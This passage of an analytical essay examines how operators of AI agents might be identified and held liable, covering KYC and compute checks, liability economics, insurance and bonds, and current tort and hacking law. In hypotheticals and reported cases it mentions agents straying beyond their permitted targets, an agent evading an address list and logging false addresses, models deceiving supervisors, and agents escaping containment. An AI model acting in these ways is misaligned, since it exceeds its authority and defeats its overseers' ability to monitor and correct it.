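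The content of individual requests didn't reveal the campaigns either. Anthropic describes a typical prompt, an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, as apparently harmless by itself. The 24,000 accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. The campaigns stood out because of repetition across accounts, synchronised timing and shared payment methods.

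Anthropic then worked out who was responsible by comparing internet addresses, technical details of the requests and reports from other companies, without relying on the names on the accounts. Some of the details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and others led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. In this case, inspection helped identify who was responsible when the account names did not. It may work less well against smaller groups, because a pattern that is obvious across hundreds of accounts could be impossible to see across five.

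Anthropic hasn't published the underlying evidence. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it has long supported US export controls and argues in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three companies had publicly responded by the time the article was published. The existence of the account networks is less open to dispute than the identity of their customers.

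Stricter identity checks raise the price of misuse, and how many people they keep out depends on what the misuse is worth to them. Suppose a network of 20,000 accounts loses 1% of them a day and must replace 200. If a false identity costs $2, the replacements cost $400 a day. If a stricter check forces the network to pay real people $100 each, they cost $20,000 a day. That would ruin a petty fraudster, but a company that trains large AI models could probably afford it.

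A bank that suspects a customer can also freeze the money in the account. An AI company can close an account, but it can't take back the answers the customer has already copied. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign, the largest of the three, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but MiniMax could still train on whatever it had collected by then.

### Checks on computing power

One response is to identify customers at a point where there are fewer of them. Egan and Heim proposed that companies renting out the computing power AI models run on should carry out KYC checks. In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a similar rule, under which US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would collect KYC information and run customer identification programmes.

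The proposal also combined attribution with inspection. Providers would have to verify foreign customers' identities and tell the government when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal drew on two presidential orders, a 2021 order on cyberattacks and a Biden administration order on AI. It was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws.

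Including resellers was sensible, given how the account networks worked. But the rule would have done little to make agents traceable. Its reporting duty concerned training models, which people who run agents usually don't do. If an agent calls a model that Anthropic or OpenAI hosts, the cloud provider's customer is that company, whose identity is already known, rather than the person running the agent. The rule also left out US customers, so an American could have rented a server for an agent without any new check.

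### Verified users and riskier abilities

Model companies are closer to the people who run agents. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets verified users use riskier abilities, and Anthropic has an equivalent programme. A developer that can't tell a paid security test from a break-in can refuse both kinds of request from ordinary accounts and still help testers it has verified.

Such a programme may also avoid one weakness of banking. The banks in the experiment were supposed to adjust their scrutiny to each customer's risk, but hardly did so. A developer can build the distinction into its software, so that unverified accounts lack the ability altogether. It would also have far fewer people to check than a bank has customers, so it could check them more carefully.

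Verification still doesn't show that this particular shop has agreed to a test, and a dishonest tester could attack the shop with the developer's help. Verified accounts are also worth more to a thief or a reseller than ordinary ones. Anthropic lists security research programmes, educational accounts and start-ups among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and says it has tightened verification for all of them.

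Stricter checks will also exclude some honest people. Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict in banking between catching criminals, protecting civil liberties and letting everyone use the system. Levi adds that banks often close the accounts of whole groups of customers, including charities, to avoid risk. An independent researcher with no employer to vouch for her might lose access to tools she needs to find and report security flaws. Developers could learn a lot about both kinds of error, accepting the wrong people and rejecting honest ones, by having outsiders apply under a mix of sound and doubtful identities, as the shell-company researchers did.

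### "Know Your Agent" in finance

Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a software agent can't become a counterparty in conventional finance unless it goes through account opening, KYC and anti-money-laundering screening, and somebody accepts liability for it. In practice, it acts through the account of a person or company that the bank has already checked.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares thin identity, which ties an AI's action to a human, with know-your-customer (KYC) rules. If an agent has a bank account behind it, the bank has already made that link. But the bank can't tell from the account whether the agent stayed within its instructions. Gong describes a chain in which the agent may rely on a model, a data supplier, a wallet company and other agents, and argues that every economically important step must stay within what the principal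 authorised. A check on the account holder covers only the start of that chain.

"Know Your Agent" is a loose name for checks meant to fill this gap, and the resemblance to KYC can mislead. The versions that He and colleagues describe rely on an agent's public reputation, which is more like a seller's rating than a passport check. An owner who plans a single fraud can abandon the agent and start another. Unless the scheme also verifies who owns each agent, the bad reputation stays with the abandoned agent and doesn't help the victim find the owner.

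The checks are weakest in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain do the work of banks and brokers. Gong notes that a software-controlled wallet can already trade there without any account in a person's name. Gong expects agents to develop fastest there for that reason, but stresses that this does not make the setting safer. A shift of agents to decentralised finance would resemble the move of laundered money away from US banks, except that an agent can switch payment methods in seconds.

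| Layer | Scheme | Whom it identifies | Agents that escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The 2024 US cloud proposal | Foreign customers of US clouds | Those on private computers or foreign clouds, and those of US customers |
| Model access | Account checks and verified-access programmes | The account holder | Those behind a reseller, and those on privately run open-weight models |
| Agent | Know Your Agent | The agent and, in some versions, its owner | Any that deal with services that don't ask |
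| Payment | Bank KYC | The account holder and, in principle, the beneficial owner | Those that spend no money or pay from an unidentified wallet |

The intruder could pass through most of these layers without being checked. He can run a freely available model on his own computer, and the shop's website accepts requests from anyone. Probing the site is free, so no payment links him to the attack. If he wants the $20,000 in a bank account, he will have to show someone an identity document, but by then the buyer will already have the customer list.

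## When does the threat of liability make people run agents more carefully?

People who run agents can often make accidents less likely by spending money on precautions, and whether they do depends partly on what they expect to pay if something goes wrong. In the stray test, the security firm's agent probes a neighbouring company by mistake. Suppose such an accident would cost the neighbour $10 million, and the firm could cut the yearly chance of one from 6% to 2% by paying staff to check each contract's address list and watch the agents. The staff would cost $200,000 a year and prevent $400,000 of expected harm, so the precaution is worth taking, but the firm would pay for it and most of the benefit would go to the neighbour.

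A firm that cares only about its own money will take the precaution when

c < d × q × min(m × h, A).

Here c is the cost of the precaution, d is how much it lowers the chance of harm, and h is the size of the harm. q is the chance that the victim traces the firm and wins. Courts may multiply the damages by m, which is normally 1. A is the firm's assets. The formula uses "min" to take the smaller of the damages and the assets, because the firm can't lose more than it has. It adapts a formula that *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) used to compare lawsuits with safety rules.

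| Case | q | m | A | Expected saving | Takes the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims always trace the firm and win | 1 | 1 | $25 million | $400,000 | Yes |
| Victims succeed 40% of the time | 0.4 | 1 | $25 million | $160,000 | No |
| The same, with higher damages | 0.4 | 2.5 | $25 million | $400,000 | Yes |
| Victims always succeed, but the firm is poor | 1 | 1 or more | $3 million | $120,000 | No |

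When some injurers escape liability, courts can in theory make up for it by making the others pay more. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives the correct multiplier as 1/q, where q is the probability that a victim succeeds. If victims succeed 40% of the time, the multiplier is 2.5. But a court would have to know q, and harms that nobody traces don't appear in court records. If victims actually succeed 80% of the time and the court still multiplies by 2.5, a firm would be willing to spend up to $800,000 to prevent $400,000 of harm.

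Better tracing raises q, the chance that a harm leads to a successful claim, but q also depends on how often victims notice harms and win their cases. If victims notice 80% of harms, trace 70% of those, and win 70% of the resulting cases, q is about 0.39. Perfect tracing would raise q to 0.56 and the firm's expected saving to $224,000, just enough to justify the precaution. If victims noticed half of the harms, perfect tracing would bring q to only 0.35, and the firm would not take the precaution. Tracing therefore deters carelessness much better when somebody also inspects what agents do.

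Multiplying damages doesn't help with the firm that has only $3 million, because it can't pay even the ordinary damages. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In Shavell's model, an injurer takes more care as the potential harm grows, but only until that harm equals its assets, so the firm would take the same precautions against a $300 million accident as against a $3 million one.

These figures assume strict liability. A negligence rule can strengthen the incentive, because a firm that takes the precaution no longer has to pay for the accidents that still happen. A firm that doesn't take it runs a 6% risk of an accident. When q is 0.4, its expected liability is $240,000, which makes the precaution worthwhile. This advantage disappears if the court excuses the firm whenever the accident would have happened even with the precaution.

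Negligence also requires more evidence. Shavell points out that the court has to observe how much care the injurer took, while under strict liability it needs to observe only the harm. For agents, that evidence would come largely from logs of what the operator checked. Under negligence, a careful firm also doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, which here amount to $200,000 of expected harm a year, so it may run more agents than it should.

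Strict liability can also discourage people from running useful agents. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing tort law fits AI agents fairly well, but lists benefits to outsiders among the features that may need special treatment. Suppose an agent that looks for security flaws in free software earns its operator $50,000, benefits other people by $300,000 and causes $100,000 of expected harm. An operator liable for all the harm would switch it off, even though it does much more good than harm.

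### Lawsuits or safety rules?

A regulator could instead require the precaution directly. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to administer.

The security firm knows which systems its agents can reach and what an error there would cost, which a regulator could hardly know for every operator. But the firm may have little idea how often a new model ignores its instructions, while the developer or a public testing body could measure this across many users. If the firm believes the precaution lowers the risk by one percentage point instead of four, it expects to save only $100,000, even if every victim's claim succeeds. Liability therefore seems better suited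 to decisions about how to configure an agent, and regulation to risks from the model itself.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when operators can't pay for the harm they cause, because a rule about precautions applies before any harm occurs and doesn't depend on the operator's assets. This matters more for agents than for most dangerous activities. Running a chemical plant takes a lot of capital, some of which a victim could seize, but a person with a laptop and a modest subscription can run an agent that does millions of dollars of damage.

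The chance of escaping a lawsuit also favours regulation where harms are hard to trace or are spread thinly over many people. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring agent may never learn why. If a shopping agent overcharges 100,000 customers by $20 each, it does $2 million of harm, but no customer would sue alone over $20. A regulator could find either problem by auditing the agent, but it would have to find the operator first. Shavell assumes that everyone obeys the rules, but the intruder, who won't sign his requests, won't apply for a licence either. Regulation would probably work better on firms that are easy to find than on the people who most need regulating.

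Liability often costs less to administer than regulation, because nobody pays for a lawsuit until harm occurs, while a regulator has to check safe operators as well. But Shavell's 2008 survey cites estimates that legal and other expenses come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives through the liability system. If one agent task in 10,000 causes $5,000 of harm and every victim is fully compensated, those expenses average about 50 cents per task. A program that screens an agent's actions may well cost less, although false alarms would add to its cost. Cheap automated inspection could therefore remove much of liability's usual cost advantage.

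These costs also make liability a poor way to compensate people. Shavell notes that insurance compensates them much more cheaply, so the case for liability must rest largely on the care it encourages. For the buyer whose $200 camera never arrives, a guarantee from the marketplace would be better than a lawsuit.

### Using both together

Lawsuits and safety rules have different weaknesses, so a combination can do better than either. Suppose a small operator's agent could do $2 million of harm and a large operator's could do $30 million. Both operators can pay in full, but victims' lawsuits succeed only 40% of the time. A basic precaution costs $50,000 and lowers the risk of harm by four percentage points. An advanced one costs another $200,000 and lowers the risk by another four points. The basic precaution is worth taking for both operators, but the advanced one only for the large operator.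 The regulator can't tell the two operators apart, so it must set the same rule for both.

| Approach | Small operator takes | Large operator takes | Yearly loss compared with the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Neither | Both | $30,000 |
| A rule that requires both precautions | Both | Both | $120,000 |
| A rule that requires the basic one | Basic | Basic | $1,000,000 |
| The basic rule plus liability | Basic | Both | $0 |

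Combining a rule with liability works because the rule makes the small operator do the minimum, while the threat of a lawsuit makes the large one do more. Shavell proves a general version of this result. When operators also face liability, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would need with the rule alone, which saves low-risk operators some expense.

Shavell also shows that combining liability with regulation adds nothing at either of two extremes. If injurers are too poor or too hard to trace, liability won't make anyone exceed the standard, so the regulator has to set the standard as though liability didn't exist. In the example, this would happen if the large operator had only $3 million, because the advanced precaution would then save it just $48,000. If victims always sued successfully and every injurer could pay, liability alone would be best. Most commercial operators of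 agents probably fall between these extremes.

### Do people take less care when victims can't sue?

Liability's effect on behaviour is hard to test because few places let some people sue but not others like them. Frakes and Gruber (2019) found such a place in the US military's health system. Active-duty patients at military hospitals can't sue over negligent care, but their family members can, as can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. When a military hospital closed, active-duty patients who moved to civilian hospitals gained the right to sue. The comparison suggests that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on inpatients by 5%, with no measurable harm to their health. According to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study, much of the difference seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests.

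Doctors therefore responded to the threat of lawsuits, but the care they added seems to have done patients little good. Operators of agents could also add precautions that do little good. A firm worried about negligence claims might ask a person to approve every action because that looks careful in court, even though Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Research on car accidents suggests that liability can also save lives. No-fault laws make injured people claim mainly from their own insurer and limit their right to sue the driver who hit them. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, estimate that this reduction in liability increased traffic deaths by about 6%. A summary of their earlier working paper, NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, gives about 10%. The data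 cover all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. This evidence is weaker than the hospital comparison because states adopt these laws for their own reasons and earlier studies reached conflicting results.

Neither finding gives a number we can apply to agents. Drivers have a reason besides liability to be careful because they could die in a crash, and doctors have professional standards and see their patients. The operator of a stray agent risks no injury and may never meet the victim, so liability could matter more for operators than for drivers or doctors. But drivers know how to slow down, whereas operators may not know which precautions work. If a precaution doesn't lower the risk, d is zero and no amount of liability makes it worth taking. For a similar reason, Arbel and colleagues argue that liability for humans won't be enough when people can't closely control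 their agents.

### Firms that can't pay

Evidence on polluting companies is closer to the case of agents, because firms decide in advance how much to spend on protecting strangers. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) studied a US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up after their insolvent subsidiaries. Some regional courts already followed a similar rule, so the decision changed little there. They compared plants in those regions with plants in regions where parent companies had faced more risk of liability.

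Plants whose parents gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% over the next five years. They also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Production didn't measurably change, so the plants seem to have polluted more for the same output. The effect was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, where the parent's liability matters most. An AI company could similarly run its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets. Identity binding would then lead the victim to the right company, but that company would have very little money to pay damages.

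Large companies can be judgment-proof too. Akey and Appel list three that faced US cleanup claims of $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of what it claimed.

Texas tried to solve the problem by making oil and gas producers buy bonds. A producer had to deposit money with the state or pay an insurer to guarantee its environmental costs in case it went out of business. Texas had required this of some producers since 1991, and a 2001 law extended the requirement to all of them. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, so Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare similar firms that came under the rule in different months.

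About 6% of producers left the industry immediately, on top of the usual departures. Among the smallest fifth of firms, the share leaving rose from 16.5% in the previous year to 28% in the year the rule took effect, while among the largest fifth it stayed at about 7%. Departing firms left 65% fewer abandoned, unplugged wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%. Well blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) fell by 51% relative to neighbouring Louisiana, although Boomhower notes that the Louisiana data are less detailed.

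The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) adds that violations fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones. The formula predicts this, because a firm that could already pay for its accidents had less reason to change. Part of the improvement came about because many of the worst firms closed, not because firms took greater care. If the same happened with agents, a bond requirement might prevent a lot of harm but also drive out some small operators who would never have caused any.

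Oil wells are also much easier to supervise than agents. A well stays where it is, and the state knows who holds the licence, so q was probably already fairly high for the harms that Texas wanted to prevent. But firms can still avoid the cost of plugging a well by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that US wells with low revenue are especially likely to pass to firms with low revenue, and that the new owners are less likely to plug them. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 per well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A company could transfer an agent to a contractor with little money far more easily than it could sell a well. A bond for agents would therefore have to cover whoever runs the agent at the time, or leave the original operator responsible until the new one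 has bought its own bond.

### What compulsory insurance would change

Compulsory insurance would provide money for victims, but it improves care only if the insurer can see how careful the operator is. Suppose the law makes the firm with $3 million buy $10 million of cover, and victims always trace the harm to the firm and win their claims. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, a fair premium is $600,000 a year without the precaution and $200,000 with it. If the insurer can check whether the firm takes the precaution, the firm will take it, because spending $200,000 on it saves $400,000 in premiums.

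If the insurer can't check whether the firm takes the precaution, it charges the same premium either way. The firm then saves nothing by being careful, not even the $120,000 it would have expected to save without insurance. Compulsory insurance could therefore ensure that victims can collect and still lead to more accidents. The insurer could make the firm pay the first part of each claim, but to justify the precaution that part would have to exceed $5 million, which is more than the firm has.

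Car insurance shows that being insured can make people less careful. Cohen and Dehejia found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers became insured. *On the Road Again*, a study of US states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum cover. Its explanation is that the higher minimums over-insured some drivers, who then drove less carefully. Better cover for victims might still be worth having, but it doesn't replace careful driving.

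The Texas insurers could look at a driller's finances and safety record. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, explains that if insurers can't observe care at all, a bond acts like a tax. High premiums discourage dangerous activity but don't make the remaining firms more careful. Past accidents are probably a poorer guide for agents, since an operator may switch to a new model every few months. An insurer would learn more by reading a sample of logs, checking which permissions each agent has and planting dangerous actions to see whether the operator's monitor stops them. Insurance would therefore create demand for inspection from insurers, who lose money if the inspection is poor.

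Insurance alone doesn't make operators easier to trace. If victims recover damages only 40% of the time, the insurer expects to pay only 40% of the harm, and the difference between its two premiums shrinks to $160,000. The firm then skips the precaution even though it is fully insured and the insurer can see everything. Operators who are hard to find may not buy insurance at all. Services could refuse agents whose IDs don't name an insurer, but this would work only if enough services checked.

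### Damages for near misses

Some harms would be too large for any insurer to pay, and after the very worst there might be no working court to hear the case. To deter such harms, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts "pull forward" the liability. They would award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. He explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is for those who build and deploy AI systems to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

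Suppose a developer's agents have a 1% chance each year of a near miss that does $1 million of damage. They also have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage, which nobody could pay for. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million a year. A near miss happens only once in a hundred years on average, so a court would have to award $10 billion after one to make the developer take that expected harm into account.

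This would make the developer much keener to prevent near misses, but preventing near misses doesn't always prevent catastrophes. A precaution that halves both risks saves the developer about $50 million a year in expected damages and prevents about $50 million of expected harm. A precaution that halves only the near misses saves the developer just as much but prevents only $5,000 of harm. The developer might choose the second because it is easier. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that companies could have strong incentives to eliminate near misses without doing much to prevent catastrophes. He proposes making damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked, so that preventing a near miss is most valuable to the developer when it also makes a catastrophe less likely.

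That seems right in principle, but a court would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened and how much particular precautions would change that chance. If the court's estimate were ten times too high, the award in the example would be $100 billion. Weil hopes that technical researchers can provide better estimates. The judgment-proof problem also remains, since very few companies could pay even $10 billion, and the award would deter a smaller developer no more than the prospect of losing all its assets. Harvard College (2026), describing a February 2026 talk by Weil, says the proposal combines the damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

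Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments properly regulate the most advanced AI systems. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives it a larger role, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem with these systems. Shavell's considerations favour the smaller role for catastrophes, since the harm exceeds anyone's assets and a lawsuit might be impossible. For ordinary accidents where victims can find the operator and the operator can pay, the same considerations give much more support to Weil's emphasis on liability.

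Weil also concedes that his scheme would work poorly if developers expected near misses to be rare. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes how that could happen if a system serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 show that lesser failures occur, but a court couldn't determine from them whether such a system would give any warning.

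## Who is liable today when an agent causes harm?

The threat of a lawsuit makes operators careful only if they expect to lose some lawsuits. Suppose the security firm's agent, which may test only the shop's server, strays onto the neighbouring company's server, guesses a default password and changes a setting that shuts down the neighbour's ordering system for a day. The neighbour pays $40,000 for repairs and loses $200,000 in sales. It could consider suing the tester who instructed the agent, the security firm that operates it, the developer of the underlying model, or the company that supplied the password-testing tool.

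Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that little case law defines who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful AI companies must be. The neighbour would have to rely mainly on older doctrines, which in the United States are mostly state law and vary by state.

### The tester and the security firm

The obvious claim against the tester is negligence. She told the agent to test the shop but never restricted it to the shop's addresses, which looks careless when a short list of allowed addresses would have been enough. She probably can't pay $240,000, but if she made the mistake in the course of her work, her employer is vicariously liable. Because the claim rests on the tester's own negligence, the neighbour doesn't have to show that the program committed a wrong.

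The firm can also be negligent in its own right. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe two ways this can happen. Negligent selection means choosing an agent without reasonable checks, such as picking a model known to ignore limits. Negligent supervision means not taking reasonable care to monitor or control the agent. If the agent picks other agents for parts of the job, they think a court is more likely to treat a bad choice as poor supervision by the firm.

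The shop, which ordered the test, is probably not liable. Gabison and Xian note that hiring a contractor doesn't create vicarious liability, and that courts look at the contract and at how much control the client exercised. The shop would be more likely to be liable if it had given the firm the wrong address.

Even if the carelessness is clear, the neighbour might not recover its whole loss. Many US courts don't let someone suing a stranger for negligence recover purely financial losses when there was no injury or property damage. If the court doesn't treat the altered server as damaged property, the neighbour could lose its claim for the $200,000 in lost sales and perhaps for the repair costs too.

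Agency law, which governs when one person's acts bind another, matters less here than when an agent makes a deal, because the neighbour never agreed to anything. If a shopping agent orders the wrong $900 sofa, Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that the outcome will probably depend on what authority the consumer gave the agent, how much authority it appeared to have, and which confirmations its workflow included. The law firm also points out that a consumer may never have seen terms her agent accepted, and that the law on this is unsettled.

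Pearson (2026) argues that end users should be shielded from negligence claims because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. This argument is fairly persuasive for a consumer who asks an agent to buy a sofa, but much less so for a security firm that configures agents for a living and knows a port scan can disrupt a fragile server.

### When is poor monitoring negligent?

Under a well-known test from a 1947 US case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose writing and enforcing address lists costs the security firm $2,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of this accident from 6% to 2%. The expected benefit is 4% of $240,000, or $9,600 a year, so leaving out the lists is negligent. The firm would not have to pay someone $100,000 a year to watch the agent for this risk alone.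 As automated monitors become cheaper, more operators will be negligent under this test if they don't use one.

Industry custom is relevant to liability but doesn't settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, which would have warned the crews. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. A firm that runs agents without a monitor could similarly be held liable, even if its competitors don't use monitors either.

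The neighbour must also prove that monitoring would probably have prevented the shutdown. Anthropic's classifier caught most real oversteps in the company's own test but missed most of the ambiguous cases in an outside test. If a monitor at the firm would have performed as the classifier did in the outside test, the firm could win on causation even if it was careless. The neighbour would have a stronger case arguing that the firm should have used an address list, because the list would almost certainly have blocked the requests.

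Herbosch compares this kind of uncertainty to medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that a patient would have recovered with proper treatment. Some US courts compensate such a patient for the lost chance of recovery. Suppose a precaution would have lowered the yearly risk from 6% to 4%, preventing a third of the accidents. Under the ordinary rule the neighbour gets nothing, because the precaution probably wouldn't have helped. Under a lost-chance rule it would get a third of its loss, or $80,000. But courts that accept this rule have mostly confined it to medicine, so the neighbour may not be able to use it yet.

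Monitoring can also create evidence against the firm that does it. If a monitor flagged the first stray request and nobody read the alert, the neighbour has a strong case. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability may similarly discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Because society relies heavily on developers to find those risks, Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is partly perverse and that governments or neutral experts should check developers' investigations in advance. Holding developers responsible for what they should have known gives them less reason to stay ignorant, but it is still much easier to use an internal report about a danger in court than to argue that someone should have written one.

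### The developer and the tool provider

The developer probably has more money than the security firm and more control over how the model behaves. Lawfare argues that the producer of an agent is generally best placed to reduce the agent's risks, because it chooses the training data, model design and safeguards, and that it can spread the cost through its prices. Gabison and Xian add that users may be unable to tell whether an agent has a dangerous defect, or to fix one they find.

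The neighbour could claim that the developer was negligent. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says claimants would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging. The best evidence might be internal tests in which the model often went outside its permitted addresses. The developer would reply that the security firm should have set a limit. Many courts would divide the loss by each company's share of the fault.

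Product liability sometimes lets a victim win without proving carelessness. Gabison and Xian list three kinds of defect in US law:

- A manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design.
- A design defect, where the design itself is unsafe.
- A warning defect, where the instructions are inadequate.

Under product liability law, the victim can sue any company in the supply chain, but it is unclear whether an agent is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over defects in the Character.AI chatbot app. Gabison and Xian, however, think that agents become more like services as they gain autonomy, and a victim of a bad service usually has to prove negligence. Oddly, victims would then have less protection as agents do more on their own.

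Design defects are hard to prove even if an agent counts as a product. Many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect instead, which would normally lead to strict liability. The claimant would then not have to propose a better design. But someone would still have to decide what data is adequate, which seems very close to a judgement about design.

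The company that supplied the password-testing tool has a good defence, since the tool did what customers buy it for. A claim against the company would be stronger if a bug had sent the requests to the wrong address. Under section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, a supplier commits an offence if it believes its tool is likely to be used for hacking offences, but an honest supplier to a security firm would rarely believe that.

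### Hacking laws look for a person's intent

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Victims with losses of at least $5,000 in a year can also sue under it. The neighbour's losses are large enough, but nobody at the security firm meant to access its server. That would change if the tester saw the agent go beyond the shop's addresses and let it continue.

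The developer is even harder to hold liable under the CFAA, which rules out civil claims for negligent software design. The developer also may not have "accessed" anything, if other courts follow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site through the shopping agent. In the stray test, the user lacks the required intent, so the CFAA may not make either of them liable.

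*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. For the stray test, his warning seems right about hacking law but too strong about negligence. The law professor Paul Ohm was more measured at a Senate hearing in September 2026. He said that the need to prove intent could limit criminal law, but that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could support civil claims (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, Roll Call, 2026).

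### Can a defendant blame the agent?

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The security firm couldn't argue that the agent acted by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. In practice the two arguments may sound very similar. The statute also doesn't make anyone liable, so the neighbour would still have to prove negligence or a defect. California's own lawsuit against OpenAI may clarify some of these questions.

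British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal had rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after the trip. This contradicted another page of the site, and Air Canada refused the refund. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

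The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but a German court reached a comparable result in June 2026. It held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). In both cases it was easy to tell which company to hold liable, because each had put the AI on its own website. The neighbour in the stray test has to work that out starting from a list of requests in a server log.

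In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI systems have no intentions, so the law should judge what they do by objective standards such as reasonable care, and hold the people who design and deploy them responsible. In their view, a company should not owe the public less care just because it replaced a human worker with a program. If a firm would be liable for a human tester who carelessly probed the wrong server, it should be liable when its agent does the same.

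This works well for the stray test, because a careful human tester would have checked the address. It is harder to apply when agents and people make different kinds of mistakes. A person would never try 3,000 passwords in a minute but might misread a contract after a long day. If the court compares the agent with a careful person, the firm could be liable for errors that no available agent avoids. If the court compares it with other agents, the standard could be low because all of them are unreliable.

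### Does existing law cope?

Herbosch argues that many scholars exaggerate how unusual AI is, and that tort law needs only targeted refinements because AI is broadly similar to traditional products. Lior also asks, in *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), whether AI differs enough from earlier technologies to need special legal treatment.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the theory of principal-agent problems, which arise when someone delegates work to an agent who knows more than they do, has discretion and may not be loyal. Employers usually respond with incentives, monitoring and the threat of punishment. Kolt argues that these may work poorly on AI agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. Gabison and Xian apply this analysis to liability law and add that models may flatter, manipulate or deceive the people who supervise them.

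This matters because a negligence claim fails if everyone was careful. Suppose the security firm had set an address list and read the logs, but the agent got around the list and recorded false addresses. Suppose also that the developer had tested the model thoroughly and never seen it do this. The neighbour would lose as much money as before, but might not be able to sue anyone successfully. Strict liability would fill this gap, but Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

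Herbosch's article also covers only systems that perform specific, targeted tasks and lack the full autonomy of humans. The agents that broke containment and attacked other companies in 2026 somewhat weaken that assumption. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, October 2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2 December 2026) says that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers.

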